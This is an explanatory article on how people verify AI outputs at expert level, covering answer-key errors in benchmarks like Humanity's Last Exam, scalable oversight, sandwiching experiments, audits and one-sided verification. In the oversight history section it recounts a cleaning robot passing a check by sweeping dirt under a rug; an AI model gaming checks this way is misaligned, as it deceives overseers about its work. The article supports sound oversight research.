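# Verifying whether AI outputs are correct when the model works at human expert level

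## What it means to verify an expert-level answer

Verifying an AI model's output means finding out whether it is correct. For a long time, people who knew the subject usually wrote down the right answers in advance, and a program compared the model's outputs with them. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen gives the example of fraud detection, where analysts label a batch of transactions as fraudulent or honest and the model does well if it agrees with them. This method assumes that the analysts know better than the model and that someone can write down the right answer beforehand. Writing the answer down beforehand works for yes-or-no questions but works badly for proofs or treatment plans.

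Suppose a topologist has wondered for years whether all spaces of a certain kind share some property, and asks a model that is about as good at this sort of work as the topologist. After a few hundred prompts, the model returns a ten-page argument that they do. (Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, starts from nearly the same situation.) The argument reads well, with standard notation and lemmas that build on one another. But on page six it applies a known theorem that holds only for compact spaces, and nothing in the first five pages shows that these spaces are compact. One more line might fix this, or the spaces might not be compact, in which case the proof fails from that step on. The topologist has to notice the step before they can check which is true.

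Najib Idrissi, a mathematician in Paris who regularly gets mathematical arguments from models, worries especially about errors that take real expertise to find because a great deal of sensible mathematics surrounds them. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes models slipping in an extra hypothesis or using a theorem in a setting where it does not apply.

### Terms

*Ground truth* is whether an output is correct. In the example, it is whether the ten pages prove the theorem, which does not depend on anyone having read them.

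An *answer key* is a set of recorded reference answers that people or programs use to score outputs. The solutions at the back of a calculus textbook are an answer key, even if some of them contain misprints.

A *verifier* is any person, program or procedure that accepts or rejects an output. The topologist is a verifier, and so is a ten-line script that compares two numbers.

A *false pass* is a wrong output that the verifier passes, as when the topologist misses the error on page six. A *false rejection* is a correct output that the verifier rejects, as when the topologist mistakes an unfamiliar but valid step for an error. The two rates have different denominators. The false-pass rate is the share of *wrong* outputs that pass, and the false-rejection rate is the share of *correct* outputs that are rejected. A verifier that passes everything is useless even though its false-rejection rate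 is zero, because its false-pass rate is 100%.

A model works at *expert level* on a task when it does that task about as well as qualified human specialists. The task has to be stated because a model could read chest X-rays as well as a radiologist and still be poor at deciding which patients need an X-ray.

An *open-ended task* has many acceptable outputs and no mechanical rule for telling them from unacceptable ones. Summarising a novel is open-ended, unlike picking the right date from four options. Mathematics is a little harder to classify, because a machine can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. The topologist's ten pages are in ordinary prose, so the task counts as open-ended for now.

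People often use "ground truth" to mean the verdict of the best verifier they have. This does little harm with weak models, but it does more when the model is as good as the verifier, because a disagreement between them then no longer shows which one is wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) keeps the verifier's verdict separate from the truth. It reports several rounds of screening language models as possible graders for an AI dental hygiene coach, and acknowledges that the screening cannot show whether any of the graders is correct. It proposes a comparison with a human expert as the next step, but warns that the expert may be wrong too.

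### What "correct" leaves out

Whether a proof is correct is a narrower question than whether it is good, because a correct proof may be useless and a flawed one may contain an idea that someone later turns into a theorem.

Originality is also separate from correctness. *Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes judging correctness by the same standard with or without AI assistance, but giving humans no credit for any component that standard AI tools can reproduce. Under those rules, the topologist could publish a flawless paper and receive almost no credit if standard AI tools could reproduce most of it.

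Good writing is the most misleading of these qualities because it affects the reader's verdict. Readers tend to take clear prose as a sign of clear thinking, and Idrissi observes that polish can make a gap harder to notice.

Mathematicians would also ask for understanding. Idrissi says that even an answer known to be correct would leave work on a question about configuration spaces unfinished if it gave no insight. OpenAI seems to accept something like this. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced results on the Kakeya conjecture and other problems, described the company's manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Understanding matters a good deal to the people involved, but it is a different problem from verification, and arguments about the two are easily confused.

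### Kinds of verifier

- An answer key passes an output that matches the recorded answer.
- A human expert reads the output and judges it from knowledge of the field.
- A judge model is a language model that someone uses to grade outputs, its own sometimes included.
- A proof assistant is software, such as Lean, that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language.
- A test or experiment puts the output to work, for instance by running the code or synthesising the compound, and looks at what happens.
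- An assisted human judges the output with help from other models, which may search it for errors or argue about it.

Most careful users combine several methods of verification. Idrissi, for example, asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with a promising argument, then reads the argument critically.

### Where the worry comes from

Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*, which now means supervising AI systems that match or exceed their supervisors at the task. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used the term more narrowly, for one of five practical research problems, in which a system's work takes too long to evaluate thoroughly every time. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's designers would reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours.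 That takes too long to do for every training run, so the designers rely on easier checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot could pass such a check by sweeping the mess under a rug, which a detailed inspection would reveal.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests one remedy, which is to show a cleaning robot its true reward only occasionally and let it learn which easily observed signals predict that reward. This makes sense because a user who inspects the office can tell whether it is clean.

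By 2022 the emphasis had moved from cost to ability. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) defined scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. No such systems existed then, so they used a method called *sandwiching*, which Cotra had proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end.

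In the first experiment, five participants answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and another five answered 100 questions about short stories that they had too little time to read. All of them could talk to an unreliable chatbot. The researchers excluded one participant from each group for doing too well unaided, because the design requires participants who are less capable than the model. With the chatbot's help, the remaining participants scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they had unaided. This is encouraging, but there were only four people per task. The researchers could score the answers only because both sets of questions came with answer keys, which they used in place of experts. The design needs either experts or an answer key more reliable than the model. Bowman and colleagues hoped to find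 methods good enough to make the experts unnecessary. But once a model works at expert level, experts no longer know more than it does, so the experiment can no longer show whether a method still works.

Both meanings are still in use. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists as separate challenges that frequent human evaluation is expensive and that complex behaviour is difficult to evaluate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) adds that humans, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks in question, so it is unclear what an overseer should do when a system trained by such methods appears to misbehave.

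Outside the research literature, the worry became popular as a joke. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao tried OpenAI's model o1 and compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The model needed many hints and made some non-trivial mistakes. According to Huyen, many people joked that if evaluating a model already took one of the brightest human minds, nobody would be qualified to evaluate the next ones. Tao later said in an interview, reprinted in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), that people had misread his remark and that he did not mean the model equalled a graduate student in every respect.

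The models have since improved a great deal. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Tao found them useful assistants but not yet peers. By September, Goldberg (2026) called it undeniable in *Mathematics and AI* that models had solved major mathematical problems and were better at some of them than most humans. Goldberg, an Oxford researcher, had not believed this until late July. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a model solved ten problems of substantial interest to specialists for roughly $2,000 of computation in total.

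### The argument in four premises

The joke has a serious version:

1. Measuring how often a model is correct requires verdicts whose errors are few compared with the model's own.
2. For open-ended tasks, no mechanical procedure supplies such verdicts.
3. Human experts do not supply them at an affordable cost.
4. Other models do not supply them, because their errors overlap with those of the first model.

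Therefore, at expert level, measured correctness becomes unreliable and people accept wrong outputs.

A reasonable person can dispute any of the four premises.

The first premise is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a model answers 980 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the verifier misjudges 5% of outputs, right and wrong alike. It then rejects 49 of the correct answers and 19 of the 20 wrong ones. The model appears to err on 6.8% of the questions instead of 2%, and most of the apparent errors are the verifier's mistakes. Somebody who knew the verifier's error rates could correct for them, so the premise is probably too strong, but they would need a way to estimate those rates. Only half of the conclusion holds in this example, because the measurement is badly off but only one wrong answer gets through. For people to accept many wrong outputs, the verifier's false-pass rate has to be high on the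 particular mistakes that strong models make.

The second premise is nearly true by definition, given what "open-ended" means, but people can dispute how much expert work it covers. Programmers can run generated code against test cases, and OpenAI's model produced a Lean certificate for each of the ten results. If enough expert work can be put in forms that allow such checks, the premise will be true but won't matter very much. Idrissi cautions that somebody must still check that the formal statement expresses the mathematics being claimed, which no proof assistant does.

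The third premise depends mostly on the word "affordable". *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) says that verifying AI solutions is often difficult even for domain experts, and that accurate labels for errors in long reasoning are expensive and slow to produce. Meanwhile, the price of the outputs has fallen sharply. Ten results for $2,000 come to $200 each, excluding the human labour of preparing the manuscripts, and a specialist who spends a week refereeing one of them costs more than that. The editors' introduction to *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), on the mathematics site Proofs and Prompts, makes the same complaint that papers are now cheap to produce but still costly to referee.

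Verification gets harder as the volume of AI output grows. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers at once, sorted into 372 groups, after giving its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution and predict that mathematicians, whose attention is limited, will fail to sort the valuable papers from the rest. This concern bears more on whether the papers are right than the other part of their objection, which is about understanding and draws on their argument since 1979 that a proof becomes accepted through a social process. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, make a similar case about AI-written code.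 They expect volume to overwhelm human oversight (the 2016 version of the problem) long before models produce anything beyond expert understanding (the 2022 version).

If checking a paper takes a week, which is a guess and surely too low for some of them, 722 papers would take one referee about fourteen years. That is too much for one person, but a whole discipline could manage it if it chose to. Experts could also check a random sample, and in some fields checking may take far less work than producing. The experts could still be wrong. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) records that OpenAI at first thought one of its ten attempts at a set of research problems was likely correct and later decided that it was not.

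How far the fourth premise holds depends on how much the models' errors overlap. If two models each get 2% of items wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 4 items in 10,000. If their errors coincide completely, both will be wrong on 200, and consulting the second model will add nothing. Real pairs presumably fall somewhere in between, and the premise holds only if they are close to complete overlap, at least on hard questions. Idrissi does not treat agreement between models as independent confirmation, because their errors are not independent. But Idrissi still consults them because their objections often save time, which they could hardly do if every model missed the same mistakes.

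## Where answer keys come from and how often they are wrong

Answer keys are popular because they spread the cost of hiring experts over every model scored with them. But as models improve, the only questions on which their scores still differ are ones that the key's writers find hard themselves.

### How experts make a key

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of very hard academic questions, usually called HLE. The organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, wanted a test harder than older ones such as MMLU. Models were already scoring above 90% on those, according to the paper's *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

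Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes collecting questions from nearly 1,000 expert contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, who competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The top 50 questions earned $5,000 each. Errors can enter at this first step, because a contributor may be mistaken or may leave out an assumption that seems obvious in their own subfield.

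The organisers then tried each question on several leading models. They kept a question with an exact answer only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. This filter made the exam hard, but it also favoured questions whose recorded answer was wrong, because a model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong. If one submission in twenty had a wrong answer, or 3,500 in total, and nearly all of these passed, they would make up 27% of the questions that reached human reviewers. One in twenty is a guess, but this kind of filter will raise the share of wrong answers whatever it was at the start.

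Next came two rounds of human review. In the first, reviewers with a graduate degree in the relevant field scored the questions and sent comments to the contributors. In the second, organisers and expert reviewers approved or rejected each question. Following a contributor's solution is quicker for a reviewer than solving the problem afresh, but it makes it easier to repeat the contributor's mistake.

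Harder questions also have fewer qualified reviewers. Anyone with a chemistry degree can check a first-year chemistry problem, but a question about one family of catalysts may have only a few dozen competent reviewers in the world. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) say in *DeepFact* that even a slight shift of topic can make checking substantially harder for an expert, and that recent benchmarks typically rely on one or two experts per item. If two experts disagree, there is no majority to decide the answer.

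One way to handle disputed questions is to discard them. GPQA Diamond, the best-known subset of the graduate-level science benchmark GPQA, is an example. *ExpHarness* (2026) explains that its 198 multiple-choice questions include only ones that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The resulting key probably has fewer errors than most, but the rule also discards questions with a correct key if either expert made a mistake.

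*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports accuracies of about 65% for experts on GPQA and 34% for non-experts with web access. The 65% presumably describes the wider pool of questions, since both validators got every Diamond question right. These figures are now mostly of historical interest. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, dropped GPQA Diamond from its main index because models scored too close to the top for the benchmark to separate them.

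Finally, the organisers freeze the key so that scores from different months are comparable. HLE's organisers paid the public to report errors until March 2025, removed questions that were easy to look up, and fixed the set at 2,500 questions in April. Freezing the key preserves any unreported errors, and answers that were right at the time can become wrong when later research overturns them.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

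Independent audits in 2025, including one by White, reported substantial noise in HLE. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the problem, the final answer and the written solution separately, several models attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams independently proposed repairs for questions that looked fixable, and in-house experts settled on the final versions. This process repaired another 1,143 questions. The remaining 689 stayed undecided because the experts disagreed, or because the question needed unusual assumptions or knowledge the auditors lacked.

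Not all 1,143 answers were wrong, because some repairs changed only the written solution, which isn't used in scoring. A better estimate comes from the change in models' scores after the repairs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 percentage points on the whole text-only set, and 38.04 points on the questions whose problem or answer the auditors had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions make up about 26% of the set (9.95 divided by 38.04). The gains of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also imply 26%. So roughly one question in four had a fault in the problem or the answer, though some of these faults were in the notation.

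Among the questions that failed the first stage, the auditors judged 38.2% of answers in biology and medicine wrong. In chemistry they judged 67.3% valid, leaving about a third wrong or undecided. In physics, engineering and the humanities they mostly could not decide, as one would expect where qualified reviewers are scarce.

The gains may be overstated because the auditors used the models' own attempts to find suspicious questions. Some repairs may have moved the key towards answers that models tend to give, which would raise scores even where the old answer was right. Experts made the final decisions, which should limit the effect but may not remove it.

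*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a smaller audit, found a lower rate. Of the 99 HLE physics questions it reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. If those 99 are typical, the true rate for such questions is probably between 10% and 25%. The study also dropped 11 questions, some of which had more than one defensible answer. One asked for a metal fatigue calculation that depends on a maximum number of loading cycles. The key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, and a model that uses it gets no credit.

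The Center for AI Safety maintains HLE-Rolling, a version of HLE that it has corrected for a year with help from outside experts. It has also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Corrections should raise scores and harder questions should lower them, so a difference in score between HLE and HLE-Rolling would be difficult to interpret.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced HLE in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 68%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 64%. Both scored 78% on reasoning, but they scored 58% and 50%, respectively, on knowledge. The best score on Scale Labs' leaderboard for the original exam is 54.8%. The announcement does not give the rule for choosing the 1,000 questions or the same models' scores on the original exam, so the higher scores could come from easier questions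 rather than better answers.

### What a wrong key does to scores

Let *e* be the share of questions whose recorded answer is wrong. A model that answers every question correctly will disagree with the key only on those questions, so its score is 1 − *e*. With 1,000 questions and *e* = 10%, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that scores 93% is less accurate, because it must have given the same wrong answer as the key on at least 30 questions.

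Errors in the key can also distort rankings. Suppose the key is wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions. Model A answers every question correctly, and model B answers 950 correctly, with its 50 mistakes all on questions where the key is also wrong. A scores 900. B scores 950 if its wrong answers match the key's, and 900 if none do. When both models are truly right on more than 1 − *e* of the questions, where *e* is the key's error rate, scores alone cannot show which is better, because all of their mistakes could fall on questions where the key is wrong.

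This is an extreme case, but B's pattern of mistakes is plausible. If an expert wrote a question and got its answer wrong, a model that learned from the same textbooks may well get it wrong too.

Adding questions reduces the chance variation in a score, which Scale Labs puts at about two percentage points either way for HLE's 2,500 questions, but it leaves the share of wrong answers in the key unchanged. Scale Labs expects the leading models to reach a "noise ceiling" on the original exam. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 models and concluded that the subset may have limited power to separate the strongest ones, though they did not trace this to wrong answers in the key. Correcting an average score for *e* would not restore the order of A and B.

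The more accurate a model is, the more likely it is to be right when it disagrees with a flawed key. Take the same 1,000 questions with 100 wrong answers in the key, and assume that a model's mistakes are spread evenly across the questions and never match the key's wrong answers. A model that is right 70% of the time will disagree with the key on 370 questions and be right on 70 of them, or 19%. A model that is right 95% of the time will disagree on 145 and be right on 95 of them, or 66%, so its disagreements are more likely to come from errors in the key than from the model's own mistakes.

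*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied this idea to statistics exams, reviewing by hand every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. In a high-school exam with 25 such questions, the review found two wrong answers in the key. The other questions with very low scores were difficult, needed an image, or referred to other questions that the models could not see. Disagreement with the key was therefore a good reason to check an answer, but not enough on its own to justify changing it.

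When an answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses marks and also looks overconfident. Zhai and colleagues measured calibration error, the mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On the questions they changed, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 before the corrections to 28 after them. Training on a faulty key would be worse than testing on one, because the developer would reward the model for wrong answers.

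### Letting models challenge the key

Huang and colleagues, at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, tested how well specialists can produce an answer key. They recruited PhD-level specialists, each with at least one first-author, peer-reviewed publication in the area, to check claims in AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed six research questions and then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident about. The test set has 15 reports, which suggests there were five specialists.

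The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the ordinary ones. They had introduced an error into 120 of these, such as a misattributed citation or an overstated conclusion, and the other 23 were sound. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly (60.8%), despite reporting high confidence.

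Rejecting every claim unread would have scored 84%. Since only 23 of the hidden claims were sound, at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes must have been wrong claims that they passed. They therefore passed between 28% and 47% of the wrong claims. An ordinary key would not necessarily be 39% wrong, because most ordinary claims are sound. In the final key, 27% of the claims that the researchers had not altered were unsupported. If all 56 mistakes were wrong claims that the specialists passed, and natural errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the specialists would mislabel about 13% of unaltered claims.

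The researchers then revised the key by a procedure they call *audit-then-score*:

1. A model checks the claims and compares its verdicts with the current key.
2. Where it disagrees, it submits a verdict with evidence and reasons.
3. A specialist compares these with the reasons already on record and accepts the change if the model has the better case.
4. The researchers score the model against the revised key.

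In the first audit, the specialists corrected about 32 of their mistakes on the hidden claims, and the model misled them into about 4 new ones. After three audits with increasingly strong checkers, accuracy rose to 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes the improvement to auditing being easier than first-time checking, because an auditor compares two concrete cases while a first-time checker has to find the evidence alone. The three audits together took only 34.5% of the specialists' time, and the initial labelling took the rest.

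However, an audit that starts from disagreements will miss any error that the model and the key share. On about 16 of the hidden claims, the specialist and the first model were both wrong, and the specialist stayed wrong after the audit. Later models found some of these errors, presumably because they made different mistakes, but an error that every available model made would remain in the key.

The same problem affects attempts to rescore a model after finding errors in a key. Huang and colleagues ran their checker on SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, and reviewed the cases where it disagreed with the key. The checker's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%. Many of the key's labels may have been wrong, but reviewing only disagreements can only raise the score. A fair estimate would also need a sample of the cases where the checker and the key agreed.

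### Questions on which experts disagree

The answer-key errors described so far could be corrected with enough effort. But competent doctors often give different answers to the same question, and nobody can say which answer is wrong. *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ignoring this disagreement can make a non-expert look as good as an expert.

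A simplified example shows why. Suppose each question has two possible answers and the key records the opinion of one randomly chosen doctor. If 90% of doctors favour the first answer, a second random doctor will match the key 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while somebody flipping a coin will match it 50% of the time. If doctors split evenly, the second doctor also matches it 50% of the time, so expertise makes no difference to the score. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, doctors average 66% and coin flippers 50%. The gap is 16 points instead of 32 only because half of the questions can't measure expertise.

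Elangovan and colleagues use the term *expected accuracy* for the score that an expert could reach given this variation in the answers. A model that scores 66% on the mixed test does as well as a doctor, even though 66% looks poor. They recommend reporting results separately for questions with high and low expert agreement, especially when the overall score is below 80%. Comparisons are more reliable on the high-agreement questions, where an expert can be expected to do well.

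This is sensible advice, but experts can agree and still be wrong, as when nine doctors in ten make a diagnosis that a later biopsy contradicts. Even when doctors split evenly over whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour, there is a correct answer. A model that could find it would be very useful, but it would score no better than a coin flip against a key made from the doctors' opinions. The question of whether to operate, however, may have no single correct answer for a key to record, since it can depend on what the patient values.

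### Why open-ended work resists a key

Most expert work is open-ended rather than a choice between two answers. A biologist might provide a large set of measurements and ask how cytokines, a type of signalling protein, change in ageing muscle. Two good analysts could use different methods and report different findings, all of them true. A complete answer key would have to list every true finding that the data support, and anyone who could write that list would have little need for the analysis.

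Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić (2026) built a test, *HEUREKABENCH*, from questions of this kind. They took 22 recent papers from *Nature* and *Cell* on gene activity in single cells, and used language models to extract ten findings from each, along with code that might support them. Human reviewers ran the code and kept a finding only if they could reproduce the published result. Of the 220 candidates, 41 survived, which became 50 open-ended questions with reference answers. Reproducing a result is a strong check on the calculation but a weaker one on the interpretation, which the original scientists could have got wrong.

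A judge model breaks both the answer and the reference into small factual statements, compares them, and rates the answer from 1 to 5. The top rating requires every fact in the reference and no contradictions. Extra findings do not lower the rating unless they conflict with the reference, because an agent may discover something true that the paper did not mention.

This rule penalises valid new findings less than an exact match would, but it doesn't distinguish them from invented ones. An agent that reports the three expected facts and two real discoveries gets the same rating as one that reports the three facts and two fabrications, provided the fabrications don't conflict with the reference. Penalising all extra findings wouldn't solve this, because real discoveries would also lose marks. An agent that correctly contradicts the paper does worst, since the judge will count the contradiction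 against it.

An answer can also match the reference for the wrong reasons. Panigrahi and colleagues worried that an agent might recall the published finding without analysing the data, so they chose recent papers, which they describe as only a partial remedy, and removed questions that models could answer from general knowledge. An agent might also reach the right conclusion through a faulty analysis, and comparing conclusions would not reveal the error.

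Human experts also give valid final answers with invalid solutions, even on questions with a single exact answer. Among the HLE mathematics questions that failed Zhai and colleagues' first stage, 59.6% had a valid final answer and 65.9% had an invalid written solution. These figures add up to 125.5%, so at least 25.5% of the questions had both.

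## When checking is easier than producing

When there is no answer key, somebody has to check the output itself, which is often easier than producing it. Almost anyone can confirm that a completed sudoku obeys the rules, even if they could never have solved it. If expert work is also easier to check than to produce, people and weaker models can keep supervising models that are better than they are.

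This reply has three premises:

1. Checking an output takes less skill or work than producing it.
2. The saving is large enough to make up for the verifier being weaker than the producer.
3. The check covers everything that could make the output wrong.

All three are true of sudoku. Whether they are true of expert work depends mostly on the kind of claim being checked.

### Certificates

A *certificate* is extra information that makes an answer quick to check. Suppose a model reports that 8,051 is not a prime number. A reader could check this by dividing 8,051 by 3, 5, 7 and so on, but would not find a divisor until 83. If the model adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, the reader can confirm the claim with one multiplication, and the two factors are the certificate. With numbers of several hundred digits, a computer can still do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but finding the factors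 is so hard that widely used encryption relies on the difficulty.

Computer scientists use *NP* to mean the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. One example is whether a lorry can visit 50 given towns in under 1,000 km, where a short enough route is a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP take vastly longer to solve than to check, and this belief gives the reply much of its appeal.

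However, the definition guarantees a certificate only when the answer is "yes". If no route under 1,000 km exists, there is no known short certificate that would always prove it, and a list of all the routes would be far too long to read. The definition also assumes that the program checking the certificate makes no mistakes, but human experts and judge models do. Finally, a problem in NP has an exact definition of a right answer, which open-ended tasks lack.

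### From counterexamples to forecasts

A single counterexample can settle a claim, just as factors or a route can. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, explains one from Anthropic's model Fable, a map in three variables. The 87-year-old conjecture said that a map built from polynomials must have an inverse overall if it has one near every point. To check the counterexample, a reader first calculates a determinant, which is −2 everywhere and shows that the map has an inverse near every point. The reader then puts in the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2). The map sends both to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't have an inverse overall.

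Finding the map was much harder. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients have to be zero, and each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

If the conjecture had been true in three dimensions, no single map could have proved it. Someone would have had to write a proof covering every such map, and readers would have had to check every step. So how hard an answer is to check can depend on what the answer is.

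Following a long proof usually takes much less work than inventing it, but because every step must hold, checking it can still take longer than the model took to produce it. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced two attacks that researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview, including one on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. A LessWrong post, *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost*, says that the model had the main idea for the AES attack after about three days and refined it over the next few. The Hacker News (2026) puts the cost of the run at about $100,000. Two researchers then spent nearly a month, and several hundred hours, becoming confident that the method was correct. Attacks like this are usually far too slow to run in full, so researchers have to check the reasoning instead.

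This example doesn't refute the first premise. The researchers took longer to check the attack than the model took to find it, but they might have needed years to find it themselves. The reply only requires that weaker verifiers can do the checking, and here they could. The time spent checking becomes a problem when hundreds of such results arrive at once.

Literature reviews are harder to check because a good one leaves nothing important out. Suppose a model reviews every trial of a certain drug. A reader can compare each summary with the trial it describes, but would have to repeat the search to confirm that no trial is missing. A partial check takes less work. If a second, independent search finds 40 relevant trials and the review includes 36 of them, the review probably covers about 90% of what exists. The true figure will be lower if both searches missed the same obscure journals. Showing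 that a review is incomplete is much easier, since one missing trial is enough.

Suppose a model forecasts that a rent cap will reduce a city's housebuilding by 10% over five years. A reader can check the sources and the arithmetic, but to judge whether 10% is about right, they would have to make their own forecast, with much the same data and skill. No certificate exists when the model makes the forecast, and even five years later, nobody can observe how many houses builders would have built without the cap.

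### Old ciphers

In September 2026, Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave GPT-6 Astra one prompt and an image of a coded 1809 letter that Napoleon had ordered his stepson to send to one of his marshals. Six hours later, the model had decoded it as a message about the positions of French and allied troops. According to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Church needed to learn very little about codebreaking or the period.

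Anyone can check a cipher key by applying it to the encrypted text and seeing whether readable text comes out. In Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, Church called the solution "mechanically testable", since a wrong key would almost certainly not produce a coherent message that fits the history. Church still spent some evenings going over it, then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify it. Tomokiyo says people using AI have solved most of the ciphers on the list since mid-September.

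A solution is most convincing when the solver had no freedom to adjust the key. Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, describes a puzzle that the royalist writer Thomas Urquhart published in 1653. It consists of two lines of 32 numbers, printed just after 32 short passages. The model worked out that each number refers to a word in the corresponding passage, and that the first letters of these words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II.

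A rough calculation shows that this is very unlikely to be luck. English carries about 1.5 bits of information per letter and a random letter carries 4.7, so about one in 10⁶¹ random 64-letter strings reads as English. The true odds are less extreme because some first letters are more common than others, but nobody could try enough rules to get such a couplet by chance.

The model also solved a longer puzzle by Urquhart, with 285 numbers, but this solution needed adjustments. Of the 275 positions that Jaff counts as readable, 231 fit the rule exactly, and the other 44 are off by one to three words. From the 159th number onwards, every number refers to the page before the expected one. Nine consecutive letters make no sense. The text is probably long enough for the solution to remain credible despite these problems, but every adjustment makes it easier for a wrong solution to look right.

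The certificate proves nothing when the text is short and the key is flexible. For example, a key that gives each sign its own letter can turn a message of ten different signs into "background" or "blacksmith", and nothing in the message favours either. The historian Láng classifies ciphers by how far people can confirm a claimed solution, partly to help readers judge the codebreaking claims that appear in the media every week. Jaff had told the model to avoid ciphers with many plausible answers, and suspects that many of the old unsolved ones can't be checked quickly. The successes of 2026 probably came disproportionately from ciphers whose solutions people could confirm.

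### Finding an error is also a search

The main objection to the reply is that looking for errors can be as hard as producing the answer. If a verifier reads a long argument and finds nothing wrong, the argument may be sound, or the verifier may have missed the flaw.

Hard2Verify is a set of 200 model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. Experts with PhD-level training judged every step. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) rechecked the set and found that five of the 42 solutions the experts had passed were wrong. One of the five concerned a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. It relied on the false claim that every cut must run all the way across, so that the pieces form parallel strips.

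A square cut in half horizontally, with only the lower half then cut vertically, shows that this is false. No three pieces share a corner, but the vertical cut stops halfway up. This counterexample takes a few seconds to check, but the experts who went through the solution step by step had missed it.

A specific error is enough to show that a solution is wrong. Such an error can be hard to find but easy to confirm, and Nie and colleagues at Stanford University designed a verifier based on this difference.

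### Separating the search from the check

A model may produce many attempts at a hard problem, few of them correct, when an expert has time to read only some. Discarding a correct attempt could lose a discovery. An approach called *one-sided verification* therefore sets a limit on the false-rejection rate and tries to reject as many wrong attempts as possible within it. The expert then reads the attempts that remain.

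Their method, OSVerify, has four steps:

1. A model splits the solution into two parts, and then splits each part again.
2. It lists possible errors in the whole solution and in each part, up to seven pieces in all. It can always see the full solution, but concentrates on one piece at a time.
3. A validator, usually the same model with different instructions, takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times for each proposed error.
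4. OSVerify rejects the solution if any one proposed error gets enough "serious" votes.

The researchers call splitting the solution into parts *hierarchical decomposition*. Checking the whole solution helps the model detect an argument that answers the wrong question, while checking a small part helps it detect a misused theorem.

The verifiers, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 mini, both released by OpenAI in 2025, were chosen because they were weak. They had neither reference solutions nor a proof assistant, and many of the solutions they checked came from stronger models. This makes the experiment a fair test of whether a weaker verifier can supervise a stronger producer.

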